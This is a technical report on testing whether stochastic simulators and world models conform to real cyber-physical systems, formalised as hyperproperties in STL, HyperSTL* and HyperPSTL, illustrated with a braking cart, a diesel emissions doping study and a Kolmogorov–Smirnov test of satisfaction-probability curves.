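# Testing whether a stochastic model conforms to a real system, stated as a hyperproperty

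## Models, real systems and properties of several runs

Conformance testing methods check whether a model agrees with a real system closely enough for results obtained on the model to hold for the system. The model may be a set of equations, a simulator or a neural network trained on recordings, and the system may be an engine, a robot arm or road traffic. Most of the research is on cyber-physical systems, which are machines in which software controls physical parts. Researchers use logic to define agreement and statistics to check for it on a limited number of runs.

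Engineers analyse models because real systems, such as automated cars, can be slow, costly or dangerous to test. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) point out that it would take hundreds of millions of kilometres on the road to show with statistical confidence that an automated car kills no more often than human drivers do. A software change can require new evidence, and road tests expose other people to the failures that testers are looking for. A simulator can repeat a rare near-collision on demand, at low cost and in many copies at once.

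Every simulated test relies on approximations of the road, the traffic, the sensors and the vehicle. A simulator that is more benign than reality misses failures and gives false confidence, while a harsher one raises false alarms, so engineers spend time on faults that exist only in the simulator. There is evidence that failures found in simulation may carry over only partly to the physical vehicle, and that different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system. About three quarters of the studies in the review try to narrow the gap between simulation and reality. But Lambertenghi and colleagues stress that narrowing it does not by itself establish that a simulated test and a physical one would give the same verdict.

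Testing conformance requires stating how close the model and the system must be, and in what respect. The survey *Model conformance for cyber-physical systems* uses the term "conformance relation" for a formal definition of how a model's behaviour relates to that of a more concrete model or the real system. A useful relation permits transfer, which means deriving a guarantee for the system from one proved or measured on the model. Transfer also saves work when a model changes. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) describes an engineer who has run many simulations to establish a guarantee and then alters the model. Ordinarily the engineer would have to repeat all the simulations, but if a few new runs show that the old and new versions conform, a slightly weaker form of the old guarantee carries over.

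### A cart that must stop before a barrier

The running example is a cart with its brakes on, moving at 4 metres per second towards a barrier 10 metres away. The friction between its wheels and the floor varies from run to run because of dust and damp. Taking gravity as 10 metres per second squared, a friction coefficient μ slows the cart at 10μ metres per second squared, so the cart travels 0.8/μ metres before it stops. It stops short of the barrier whenever μ is above 0.08. An engineer has a simulator of this cart and wants to use it to learn how the real cart will behave.

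A trace is the record of a system's observed values over time in one run. Here the observed value is x, the distance left to the barrier, and a negative x means the cart has crossed the barrier's line. In practice a trace is a finite list of time-value pairs. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), a software tool for checking traces, takes such lists as input. With μ = 0.1 and one reading per second, the distances are 10, 6.5, 4, 2.5, 2 and 2 metres.

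The cart is a stochastic system, meaning that its trace depends on chance as well as on its input. Qin and colleagues model such a system as a function that takes an input signal and a random outcome and returns an output signal, so the same input can give different traces. Wang, Zarei and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical Systems*, put all the randomness into the system's parameters, so that the input and parameters together determine the trace. For the cart, the braking command is the input and μ is the parameter. If μ is uniformly distributed between 0.06 and 0.26, the cart stops in time with probability (0.26 − 0.08)/0.20 = 0.9. This probability is a property of the whole distribution of traces, not of any single trace.

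### Requirements on one trace

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for stating requirements on a single real-valued trace over time. Its formulas combine comparisons such as x > 0 with "not", "and", "or" and temporal operators. "Always" requires a condition to hold at every moment of an interval, and "eventually" requires it to hold at least once in the interval. Both are derived from the operator "until". In an electronics example from Maler and Ničković, who introduced the language, the size of a signal must always stay below 6, and whenever a trigger rises, the signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

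Suppose the cart carries a load that workers collect at the barrier, so the cart must come close to the barrier without touching it. Over the first five seconds, x > 0 must always hold, and x < 3 must hold at some point.

A yes-or-no verdict on such a requirement throws information away. As Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, observe, it treats a value a hair above its limit exactly like one far above it, although noise or a rounded constant could reverse the verdict in the former case. Robustness repairs this. It is a number saying by how much a trace satisfies a requirement (positive) or violates it (negative), and a few rules suffice to compute it:

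- For x > c the robustness at a given moment is x − c, and for x < c it is c − x.
- "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the smallest value in its interval, and "eventually" takes the largest.

For the run with μ = 0.1 the calculation looks like this.

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance x, which is also the margin for x > 0 | 10 | 6.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
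| Margin for x < 3, that is, 3 − x | −7 | −3.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The smallest entry in the middle row is 2, so "always x > 0" has robustness 2. The largest entry in the bottom row is 1, so "eventually x < 3" has robustness 1. The full requirement joins these conditions with "and", so its robustness is the smaller value, 1, and the cart meets it with a metre to spare. On a floor with more grip (μ = 0.2), the distances are 10, 7, 6, 6, 6 and 6. The cart never gets near the barrier, but it stops three metres too early, so the second condition and the full requirement both have robustness −3.

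Donzé and Maler show that the sign of this number always matches the yes-or-no verdict. They also restate an earlier result that a disturbance cannot change the verdict if it stays smaller than the robustness at every moment. The first cart would therefore still pass with a sensor error of up to 90 centimetres. Yamaguchi and colleagues show how the number adds information to the verdict, using two runs of a controller whose output must never exceed 1.1. One run passes narrowly, with a robustness of +0.048. The other fails with −0.198, because its output peaked at 0.198 above the limit.

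Robustness computed on a sampled trace covers only the sampled moments, so it would miss a brief contact with the barrier between two readings. It also measures error in value and is a poor guide to error in timing. If the cart had to come within 3 metres of the barrier in the first three seconds, the run with μ = 0.1 would pass with robustness 0.5, but the same run started half a second late would fail. Donzé and Maler define a separate time robustness, which measures how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes.

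### Properties of sets of traces

Every requirement so far concerns a single trace. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, call such a requirement a trace property and identify it with the set P of traces that meet it. A system, represented by the set T of all traces it can produce, satisfies P when every trace in T is also in P (T ⊆ P). A single trace outside P therefore shows that the system violates the property, whatever its other traces are.

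A hyperproperty is a property of a set of traces, so checking it may require comparing several traces. Formally, it is a set H of sets of traces, and a system with trace set T satisfies it when T ∈ H. Clarkson and Schneider started from computer security but also give an example from service contracts. Requiring a mean response time below one second in each run is a trace property, while requiring it over all runs together is a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable if enough other runs are fast. "The cart stops in time with probability at least 0.9" is also a hyperproperty. The definition can handle probabilities because the states that make up a trace can include the probability of each step.

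Removing traces from a system can break a hyperproperty but never a trace property. Suppose that the cart must stop, on average, at most 5 metres from the barrier. Two runs that end at 2 and 6 metres satisfy this requirement, because their average is 4 metres. Without the closer run, the average is 6 metres and the requirement fails. The result of testing a hyperproperty can therefore depend on which runs the tester records, whereas one violating run is enough to show that a trace property fails.

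Agreement between a model and a system is a hyperproperty, and two small sets of traces show why checking traces one at a time cannot decide it. Each trace records only whether it came from the model or the system and where the cart comes to rest.

- Set A: the simulated cart stops 2 metres from the barrier, and so does the real one.
- Set B: the simulated cart stops 6 metres from the barrier, and so does the real one.

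In both sets the simulator is exactly right, so a sound check must accept all four traces. But the simulated run from A disagrees with the real run from B, because the carts stop 4 metres apart. A check that examines one trace at a time must still accept this pair, since it accepted each trace in its original set. Only a check that compares the two traces can detect the disagreement.

Strictly, the definition of a hyperproperty covers one system, but here there are two, the model and the real system. Clarkson and Schneider handle this by forming a product, a single system in which each trace is a pair of traces, one from each original system. Some relations between the model and the real system then become ordinary trace properties of the product, though each trace of the product still contains two runs.

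Randomness complicates the comparison. The real cart may stop at 2 metres on one run and at 6 on the next only because the floor has changed, so a single pair of traces cannot prove the simulator right or wrong. The comparison has to concern probabilities, either the probability with which each side meets a requirement or the probability that paired traces lie close together. HyperSTL extends STL with the quantifiers "for every trace" and "there is a trace". Wang and colleagues introduced HyperPSTL, which replaces these quantifiers with probabilities and so can express such comparisons.

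### Conformance to a requirement and conformance to another system

Engineers also use "conformance" for the relation between a system and a written specification. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2020) excludes that sense, and so does this report. Two systems can meet the same specification without conforming to each other. For example, a simulated cart that always stops at 2 metres and a real cart that always stops at 6 metres both meet the requirement "never touch the barrier", but they stop in different places.

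The Volkswagen emissions scandal, which the same paper discusses, shows why the second relation needs a separate test. The cars' software controlled emissions differently in the laboratory and on the road. The laboratory runs met the legal limit, but comparing them with road runs would have exposed the difference. The two "systems" here were one car under two sets of conditions, which the definitions allow.

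*Notions of Conformance Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Khakpour and Mousavi, describes model-based conformance testing, in which engineers use the model as the standard and apply test cases generated from it to find faults in the system. To check whether a simulator can be trusted, engineers instead test the model, using the real system as the standard.

### Policies and world models

So far the cart's brakes have stayed on, but an agent would adjust them. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions from what it has observed, for instance "brake harder if the distance is shrinking faster than planned". These actions are the system's input and affect what the agent observes next.

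A world model is a learned model that predicts an agent's next observation from past observations and actions. A very small one would be a network trained on recorded runs of the cart to predict the next distance from the distances and braking commands so far. Developers can feed the network's predictions back into it to produce whole traces, which lets them try out a policy without moving a real cart. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists world models among the key methods for building machines that act in the physical world.

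Such a model is useful for testing the policy only if the policy would perform about as well outside it. Researchers are already trying to guarantee this kind of transfer. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) aims to bound the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed stochastic simulator, as a function of the state and the control input. A controller designed on the simple model should then meet its requirements in the simulator with a stated probability. The simulator stands in for the real machine, so the guarantee extends to the machine only if the simulator conforms to it. For a world model, the corresponding question is whether a conformance test on finitely many traces could certify that the model faithfully represents the environment in which the agent will be deployed.

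## Writing conformance as a formula over two traces

Any formula that compares a model trace with a system trace needs a measure of the distance between them. The simplest is the pointwise distance, which is the largest gap between the traces at any one moment. It works badly when one trace runs slightly ahead of the other, which happens often with physical machines because clocks drift and drivers press pedals late.

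### Distance in value and in time

The table gives the simulated cart's trace for μ = 0.1 and two possible recordings of the real cart. In the late run, the real cart behaves exactly as simulated but starts one second later. In the high-grip run, the floor has more friction (μ = 0.16), so the cart stops 5 metres from the barrier instead of 2.

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
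| Simulated cart | 10 | 6.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Real cart, late run | 10 | 10 | 6.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Real cart, high-grip run | 10 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The pointwise distance from the simulated trace is 3.5 metres for the late run and 3 metres for the high-grip run. The high-grip run is therefore the better match by this measure, even though the cart's load requires it to come within 3 metres of the barrier, which it does in the late run but not in the high-grip run. Signals that jump make the problem worse. *Weak Convergence of Probability Measures* (2020) gives the example of two signals that step from 0 to 1 at slightly different times. Their pointwise distance is 1, however close the steps are. A warning lamp that lights a millisecond late would therefore be as far from the correct signal as one that never lights.

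Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos (2014), in *Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework*, measure closeness with a tolerance τ in time and a tolerance ε in value. Two traces y and z are (τ, ε)-close when both of these conditions hold:

- For every reading y(t) there is a reading z(s) with |t − s| ≤ τ and |y(t) − z(s)| ≤ ε.
- For every reading z(s) there is a reading y(t) within the same tolerances.

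The search for partners must run in both directions. If z had one extra dip below zero, every reading of y could still have a partner in z, and only a search from z to y would detect the dip. For a fixed τ, the smallest ε that works is the largest gap, over all readings in both traces, between a reading and the nearest value in the other trace within τ seconds. With τ = 1, the late run gets ε = 0, because each of its readings has an exact partner at most one second away. The high-grip run still needs ε = 3, because no shift in time moves a cart standing at 5 metres to 2 metres.

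If a real trace is close to a simulated one in this sense, properties of the simulated trace carry over in a weaker form. Suppose x stays above 0.5 in a simulated trace and a real trace is (τ, 0.5)-close to it. Every real reading lies within 0.5 metres of some simulated reading, so x stays above 0 in the real trace. Deadlines also loosen. If the simulated cart comes within 3 metres of the barrier by the fourth second, the real cart comes within 3 + ε metres by second 4 + τ. Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos gave rules for rewriting a whole formula in this way. Gazda and Mousavi (2020), in *Logical Characterisation of Hybrid Conformance*, proved that those rules are looser than necessary, because some systems satisfy every rewritten formula without being close to the model. They gave tighter rules that characterise closeness exactly.

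(τ, ε)-closeness ignores the order of events. Suppose a simulated brake applies a pressure of 1 for a second and then 2 for a second, while the real brake applies 2 and then 1. With τ = 1, every value has an exact partner, so the traces are close with ε = 0. *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric* (Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu, 2015) uses a stricter distance that preserves order. It allows a retiming, a continuous, strictly increasing function r that maps each moment of one trace to a moment of the other. The traces conform if some retiming moves no moment by more than τ and keeps |y(t) − z(r(t))| ≤ ε for every t. No retiming can swap the two pressures, so the brake traces conform only if ε is at least 1. Deshmukh and colleagues proved a transfer theorem for this metric too, and built a tool that computes it for models in Simulink, a widely used simulation program.

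### Every pair, or a match for every trace

HyperSTL, which Nguyen, Kapinski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Hyperproperties of real-valued signals*, has variables that stand for whole traces. Let π₁ range over the traces of the model and π₂ over those of the system, let u be the input, and let "close" stand for any of the distances above. There are two natural ways to write conformance:

- All-pairs formula: ∀π₁ ∀π₂ (the inputs u are equal → π₁ and π₂ are close)
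- Matching formula: ∀π₂ ∃π₁ (the inputs u are equal and π₁ and π₂ are close)

The all-pairs formula suits systems without randomness, where the starting conditions and the input determine the trace. Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, define conformance this way and test it by searching for a counterexample. They run the model and its implementation side by side on the same input, as a product of the kind Clarkson and Schneider describe. Closeness can then be written as an ordinary temporal-logic formula that uses time-shifted copies of each output to allow for the tolerance τ. A search program varies the input to minimize the formula's robustness, and a negative value means the two traces do not conform.

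Abbas and colleagues tried this on two models of an engine's fuel control, one of which replaced look-up tables with polynomials. With τ fixed at 0.01 seconds, the smallest ε for which the search found no violation was about 0.718. That is a large difference for one of the outputs, an air-to-fuel ratio scaled so that its ideal value is 1. The search may have missed the worst input, so the result doesn't prove that the models conform at that ε.

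Abbas and colleagues argue that engineers often cannot check the implementation against its written requirements instead of comparing it with the model, because they may know too little about how a bought-in component works and some requirements exist only in plain language. Much of a complex machine's behaviour is also not specified at all. If the implementation stays close to the model, it shares the model's unspecified behaviour, which engineers have had a chance to examine.

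The all-pairs formula is too strict for a system with randomness. With μ between 0.06 and 0.26, the cart may come to rest up to 3.3 metres beyond the barrier's line or up to 6.9 metres short of it. Even a perfect simulator would produce pairs of traces more than 10 metres apart, so the formula would reject it. The formula also holds vacuously if no recorded model trace has exactly the same input as a recorded system trace, in which case even the worst simulator passes.

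The matching formula accepts the perfect simulator, since each real trace has a close simulated trace. But it can also accept a model that produces traces the system never would. A simulator in which μ ranges from 0.01 to 1 passes, even though it includes carts that slide as if on ice. For systems with several possible traces per input, Gazda and Mousavi prevent this by also requiring a close system trace for every model trace.

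Even the two-way version does not depend on how often each trace occurs. A simulator could have the right range of μ, from 0.06 to 0.26, but have μ below 0.08 in half of its runs. It could produce exactly the traces that the real cart can, so it would pass in both directions with ε = 0. But its cart would stop in time in 50% of runs, compared with 90% for the real cart.

The matching formula is also harder to test. One bad pair refutes the all-pairs formula, but to refute the matching formula, a tester must show that some system trace has no model trace close to it, and a finite sample of model traces cannot establish that.

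### Reachable sets and simulation relations

If "close" means "identical", the matching formula requires every trace of the system to also be a trace of the model. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) compares this relation with reachset conformance, which is weaker, and simulation conformance, which is stronger.

Reachset conformance checks each moment separately. The reachable set at time t contains every output the model can have at t, and the system's output must lie in this set at every t. In the formula, "there is a model trace" moves inside "at every moment", so a different model trace can match the system at each moment. Lützow and colleagues illustrate this with a pendulum at rest. A disturbance moves it to angle a or −a at the first step, and it has the same angle at the second step. The reachable set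 is {a, −a} at both steps, so a system that went from a to −a would pass, although no model trace does this.

Reachset conformance still transfers many safety results. If no trace of the model reaches the barrier, then no trace of the system does either. Reachset conformance does not transfer the property "the angle at the second step equals the angle at the first", which holds for every trace of the pendulum model but may fail for the system. Containment of whole traces transfers this property and other linear temporal logic properties of the outputs.

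Simulation conformance also compares internal states, so it transfers properties of those states, but testers must be able to measure them. In the approximate simulation relation that Khakpour and Mousavi describe, two states may be related only if their outputs differ by at most ε. Each step from one state must also have a counterpart from the other that differs by at most τ in duration and leads to related states. The matching formula lets one choose a model trace after seeing the whole system trace, whereas a simulation relation requires each matching step to leave the model able to match whatever the system does next. For systems whose input determines their output, Khakpour and Mousavi proved that (τ, ε)-closeness yields such a relation in both directions, with the time tolerance doubled to 2τ.

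Lützow and colleagues also show how to repair a model that does not conform. They keep its equations and add uncertainty to its starting state and inputs until the model covers every measured trace. They use a linear program to choose the uncertainty that makes the reachable sets as small as possible. Keeping these sets small limits the number of traces that only the model can produce, which the matching formula alone would not do.

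### The freeze operator and HyperSTL*

A HyperSTL comparison such as |x(π₁) − x(π₂)| ≤ ε reads both traces at the same moment, which leaves no room for a tolerance in time. Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues (2022), in *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space*, therefore add a freeze operator and call the extended logic HyperSTL*. The operator, written ∗, stores the current moment. Later parts of the formula can then refer to x*(π₁), the value that the trace π₁ had at the stored moment. Half of (τ, ε)-closeness becomes:

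always ∗ ( |x(π₂) − x*(π₁)| ≤ ε at some moment at most τ later or at most τ earlier )

The other half is the same formula with π₁ and π₂ exchanged. For the simulated cart and the late run, when the operator stores the moment t = 2, the frozen value x*(π₁) is 4. With τ = 1, the search window in the late run is from second 1 to second 3, and the value at second 3 is 4.

Real recordings rarely have readings at the same moments, so Biewer and colleagues let each formula be true, false or undefined. Under this scheme, a conformance formula written without the freeze operator can be true even though it compares no readings. In their example, one trace has readings at times 0, 2 and 4 and the other at times 0, 1 and 3. The formula "the traces are equal at every moment from 1 to 4" is true whatever the readings are, because the traces never have a reading at the same moment in that interval. The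 version with the freeze operator avoids this problem by requiring a partner for every reading.

The same paper describes a monitor that checks the combinations of traces one by one for a finite set of recordings. Here, "there is a trace" can only mean "there is a recorded trace".

### Testing a diesel car for software doping

Biewer and colleagues designed HyperSTL* to detect software doping, meaning hidden changes to a product's behaviour that work against its users or the public. The emissions scandal is the best-known case. Their formula requires that whenever the inputs of two runs of one car have stayed close so far, the outputs are close too. This is the all-pairs formula with a tolerance on the inputs, so the two drives no longer need exactly the same speeds.

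The tests, in November 2020, used a three-year-old Nissan NV200 Evalia with a 1.5-litre diesel engine. The car stood on rollers while a person drove it through a prescribed speed profile. The input was the speed, recorded once a second, and the output was the total nitrogen oxides (NOx) emitted per kilometre. The reference result was 182 milligrams per kilometre, averaged over two runs of the official European test cycle, which lasts 1,180 seconds. The legal limit was 80 milligrams per kilometre, and the car's papers listed 60.8.

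The team then drove three variations of the official cycle, twice each. One reordered some segments, another ran the cycle twice without a break, and the last added a wave of up to 5 kilometres per hour to the speed. A run counted as comparable with the reference if its speed stayed within 15 kilometres per hour of the official profile, after adjusting for the planned reordering or repetition. A comparable run violated the formula if its emissions differed from the reference by more than 180 milligrams per kilometre. The last three columns of the table give the largest speed deviation, in kilometres per hour, under three time tolerances.

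| Test run | NOx (mg/km) | Above reference | τ = 0 s | τ = 2 s | τ = 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered, first run | 392 | 210 | 16 | 16 | 11 |
| Reordered, second run | 316 | 134 | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| Repeated, first run (second half) | 382 | 200 | 15 | 11 | 9 |
| Repeated, second run (second half) | 408 | 226 | 25 | 10 | 8 |
| Wave, first run | 483 | 301 | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Wave, second run | 632 | 450 | 13 | 9 | 9 |

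With no tolerance in time, only three of the six runs are comparable, and two of them violate the formula. The other three pass automatically because the driver braked or accelerated too early or too late. A tolerance of two seconds makes two of these comparable, and a tolerance of three seconds makes the last one comparable too. All three then violate the formula, for a total of five violations in six runs.

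The repeated cycle is the strongest evidence. Common emission-cleaning techniques need a hot engine, so the second half should have been cleaner than the first, but emissions nearly doubled. A timer that reduced the cleaning after 1,180 seconds would explain this, and Biewer and colleagues found no physical explanation. The wave cycle is weaker evidence because frequent acceleration can itself raise emissions, though they considered the increases, by factors of 2.7 and 3.5, too large for acceleration to explain.

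The study shows that a hyperproperty can be tested on a physical machine, but its formula does not account for randomness. The car's cleaning system has regeneration phases that start at times an outside observer cannot predict, and emissions in the two runs of the wave cycle differed by 149 milligrams. With only two runs per cycle on one car, chance variation in one run could count as a violation. The researchers reduced this risk by comparing totals over the whole cycle and by allowing emissions to almost double. They computed the speed deviations for a range of time tolerances τ after the drives, but a regulator using the method would have to fix τ in advance.

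### HyperPSTL

HyperPSTL, with its probabilities in place of quantifiers, does leave room for chance. In their 2019 paper, Wang and colleagues define formulas φ and probability expressions p together:

φ ::= a^π | φ^π | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | φ U[t₁, t₂] φ | p ⋈ p

p ::= P^Π φ | P^Π p | f(p, …, p)

Here a^π is a basic condition on the trace π, such as "x > 0 on π". The expression φ^π applies the formula φ, which has no free trace variables of its own, to π. "Not", "and" and "until" (U) work as in STL, with all traces advancing in time together. The symbol ⋈ stands for a comparison such as < or ≥. In the second line, Π is a set of trace variables, and f is any ordinary function of probabilities, such as a difference or a ratio.

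P^Π φ is the probability that φ holds on traces drawn under a fixed input, one for each variable in Π. All the traces start from the same initial state, and in HyperPSTL they are drawn independently.

Wang and colleagues give two examples that resemble the two kinds of conformance. The first is a Toyota engine controller whose physical parameters vary from engine to engine. Its formula puts a single probability on a pair of traces, requiring two independently drawn engines to reach their working range within δ seconds of each other with probability at least 1 − ε. The second is fairness between two servers, which requires the probability that one server becomes overloaded much earlier than the other to be nearly the same as the probability that it becomes overloaded much later. This formula subtracts one probability from the other and places the difference inside a further probability.

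Strictly, the grammar attaches each basic condition to a single trace, so it does not include conditions on the distance between two traces. Wang and colleagues nevertheless use such a distance in a formula for detecting faults, and conformance needs the same small extension to the grammar.

### Two systems in one formula

HyperPSTL formulas describe one system with one initial state, so the model and the real system need a new, shared initial state. From this state, a fair coin toss at time zero leads into either the model or the real system, and every trace carries a permanent label, m for the model or s for the system. In Wang and colleagues' terms, the coin is one more random parameter.

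A formula can now pick out the traces it needs by their labels. The probability that the model satisfies φ is a conditional probability, namely the probability of φ given the label m:

P^π (m^π ∧ φ) / P^π (m^π)

The denominator is 1/2 because of the coin. Replacing m with s gives the corresponding probability for the system. For a pair, the formula requires the label m on π₁ and s on π₂, so the denominator is 1/4. The coin is only a mathematical device, and in practice the tester runs the simulator and the real cart separately without tossing one.

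This encoding requires dividing one probability by another, which the version of the logic with a single trace variable and no arithmetic cannot express. Wang and colleagues prove this with a small example. A random process moves from its initial state to one of three end states, each with probability 1/3, so the probability of a single event can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, while the ratio of two such probabilities can be 1/2.

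In the side-by-side construction of Abbas and colleagues, whoever builds the joint system decides which runs are paired. With the added initial state, the model trace and the system trace are drawn independently.

### The two probabilistic definitions

With π₁ again standing for a model trace and π₂ for a system trace, the two main definitions of conformance for random systems are short:

- Paired-trace conformance: P^(π₁, π₂) (distance between π₁ and π₂ < ε) ≥ 1 − δ
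- Satisfaction-probability conformance: | P^π₁ φ − P^π₂ φ | < c

Paired-trace conformance is defined without a requirement, and satisfaction-probability conformance is defined without a distance. Three versions of the cart show that neither implies the other. The requirement φ is that the cart stays clear of the barrier, and ε is half a metre. A negative position means the cart has crossed the line.

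| Simulated cart stops at | Real cart stops at | Probability that the traces are close | Difference in the probability of φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 6 m | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 m | −0.05 m | 1 | 1 |
| 2 m or 6 m, equally likely | 2 m or 6 m, equally likely | 0.5 | 0 |

The first row is the earlier example of two carts that meet the same requirement but stop in different places. When the carts stop 5 centimetres on either side of the line, the traces almost coincide, but one cart always meets the requirement and the other never does. In the last row the simulator is exactly right, but only half of the pairs are close, because independent draws combine a 2-metre run with a 6-metre run half the time.

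Since HyperPSTL allows one probability inside another, it can also express a probabilistic counterpart of the matching formula:

P^π₂ ( P^π₁ (distance between π₁ and π₂ < ε) ≥ q ) ≥ 1 − δ

For nearly every system trace, a random model trace must be close to it with probability at least q. The exact simulator in the last row of the table satisfies this with q = 0.5. But a low q allows the model to produce many traces that the system never would, which is also a defect of the matching formula.

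Satisfaction-probability conformance depends heavily on the choice of φ. Suppose a crude simulator uses μ = 0.07 in 10% of its runs and μ = 0.25 in the rest. Its cart stops before the barrier with probability 0.9, the same as the real cart, so the simulator would conform if φ only required the cart to stop in time. But the real cart stops less than 3 metres short of the barrier in about 17% of runs, and the simulated cart never does, so with c = 0.1 the simulator would not conform if φ required the cart to stop that close.

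HyperPSTL cannot express the obvious remedy, which is to require that, for every number d, the two carts stop less than d metres short of the barrier with nearly the same probability. There are infinitely many values of d, and a formula can join only finitely many conditions. Its variables stand for traces, so it also cannot express "for every requirement φ in this set". In their paper on probabilistic conformance, Wang and colleagues therefore define agreement over a set of STL requirements and test for it with a dedicated statistical method.

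## Comparing the probabilities with which the two systems satisfy a requirement

Satisfaction-probability conformance, as written above, compares the model and the system on a single requirement φ. Wang and colleagues extend it to a set Φ of STL requirements, which may be infinite. When the model and the system receive the same input, their probabilities of satisfying each φ in Φ must differ by less than the tolerance c. For example, if the simulated cart meets φ with probability 0.95 and c is 0.05, the real cart meets it with a probability above 0.90. The definition doesn't require equations for the model or the system, so both can be black boxes that produce traces. Robotics researchers make the same comparison for single tasks. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) lists the squared difference between a policy's success rates in simulation and in reality among its measures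 of transfer.

Whether two systems conform on a requirement can depend on its deadline. In their paper on HyperPSTL, Wang and colleagues give the example of a queue with room for two tasks. On average, one task arrives per unit of time, and the server completes tasks at a rate of two. When the queue first holds one task, the server completes it within one time unit, before another arrives, with probability 0.633. When the queue first holds two tasks, the server completes one of them within one time unit with probability 0.865. The difference is 0.23, so these two conditions would conform at c = 0.3. With longer deadlines, the difference grows past 0.3 towards 1/3, because in a third of cases another task arrives before the server completes the first.

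### From infinitely many deadlines to two curves

An engineer who does not know which deadline will matter wants the two systems' probabilities to agree for every deadline. Parametric STL can cover all the deadlines with one formula by using a letter in place of a number. The letter can replace a threshold, as in "x > d", or a time limit, as in "within t seconds" (*Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2015). One such formula represents infinitely many requirements, so a tester cannot estimate the pair of probabilities for each requirement separately.

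Wang and colleagues solve this problem for monotone formulas. In a monotone formula, raising the parameter either never turns a pass into a failure or never turns a failure into a pass. "The cart is at rest within t seconds" is monotone in t, and the argument for it has four steps:

1. A trace that meets the requirement for t = 4 also meets it for t = 5 and for every later deadline.
2. Each trace therefore has a single critical value T, the earliest deadline it meets. For the simulated run with μ = 0.1, T is 4 seconds. For the late run it is 5 seconds, and for the high-grip run it is 2.5.
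3. A trace meets the requirement for a given t exactly when T ≤ t. The probability of meeting it is P(T ≤ t), which, as a function of t, is the distribution function of T. Call this function F for the model and G for the system.
4. The two sides conform for every deadline if the curves F and G are less than c apart at every t. The tester only needs to know the largest vertical gap between them, γ = max |F(t) − G(t)|.

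The same argument works for thresholds. A trace satisfies "always x > d" for every d below its smallest distance to the barrier, and that smallest distance is its robustness for "always x > 0". Comparing the satisfaction probabilities for all d therefore amounts to comparing the two systems' robustness distributions.

A formula's structure often shows whether it is monotone. *An Efficient Formula Synthesis Method with Past Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) gives a rule for the direction: each "not" that applies to the part containing the parameter reverses the direction. "The cart stops between d and d + 1 metres short of the barrier" is not monotone, since a trace passes only for a limited range of d. However, the probability of stopping in that range is a difference between two values of a distribution function, so if the two systems' distribution functions are less than c apart everywhere,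 their probabilities for any such range differ by less than 2c.

Wang and colleagues extend the method to several parameters by treating the satisfaction probability as a joint distribution function. This works when each parameter has its own critical value, as in "at rest within t seconds and at least d metres short of the barrier". It can fail when the parameters interact, as in "come within d metres of the barrier by time t". The simulated run with μ = 0.1 is 4 metres away at second 2 and 2.5 metres away at second 3, so it satisfies the requirement for d = 4 and t = 2, and for d = 2.5 and t = 3. If distance and time had separate critical values, the run would also satisfy it for d = 2.5 and t = 2, but the run is still 4 metres away at second 2.

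### Testing the largest gap

The tester runs the model n times and the system m times and records the critical value of each trace. Let Fₙ(t) be the share of model traces with a critical value of at most t, and Gₘ(t) the same share for system traces. The largest gap between Fₙ and Gₘ, δ, estimates γ. The verdict is "conforms" if δ < c and "does not conform" if δ > c.

Suppose the verdict is "conforms" but γ is really above c. Then sampling has made the gap look smaller by more than c − δ. By the triangle inequality, sampling can change the gap by at most the largest value of |(Fₙ − F) − (Gₘ − G)|, and the theory behind the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a classic test for comparing two distributions, gives the probability of an error that large. The same reasoning with the signs reversed covers a wrong "does not conform". In both cases

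confidence ≥ H( |δ − c| · √(mn/(m + n)) ), where H(x) ≈ 1 − 2e^(−2x²)

Confidence here means the lowest probability that the verdict is right. Wang and colleagues' algorithm draws traces in batches until the confidence reaches a chosen level. However, the confidence formula assumes a sample size fixed in advance, so checking repeatedly weakens its guarantee. They also have to assume that γ does not equal c, because otherwise the observed gap would stay near c and the sampling might never stop.

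Suppose five simulated carts stop after 1.8, 2.2, 2.6, 3.5 and 5.0 seconds, and five real carts stop after 2.0, 2.8, 3.2, 4.1 and 6.0 seconds.

| Seconds | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of simulated carts at rest | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of real carts at rest | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
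| Gap | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

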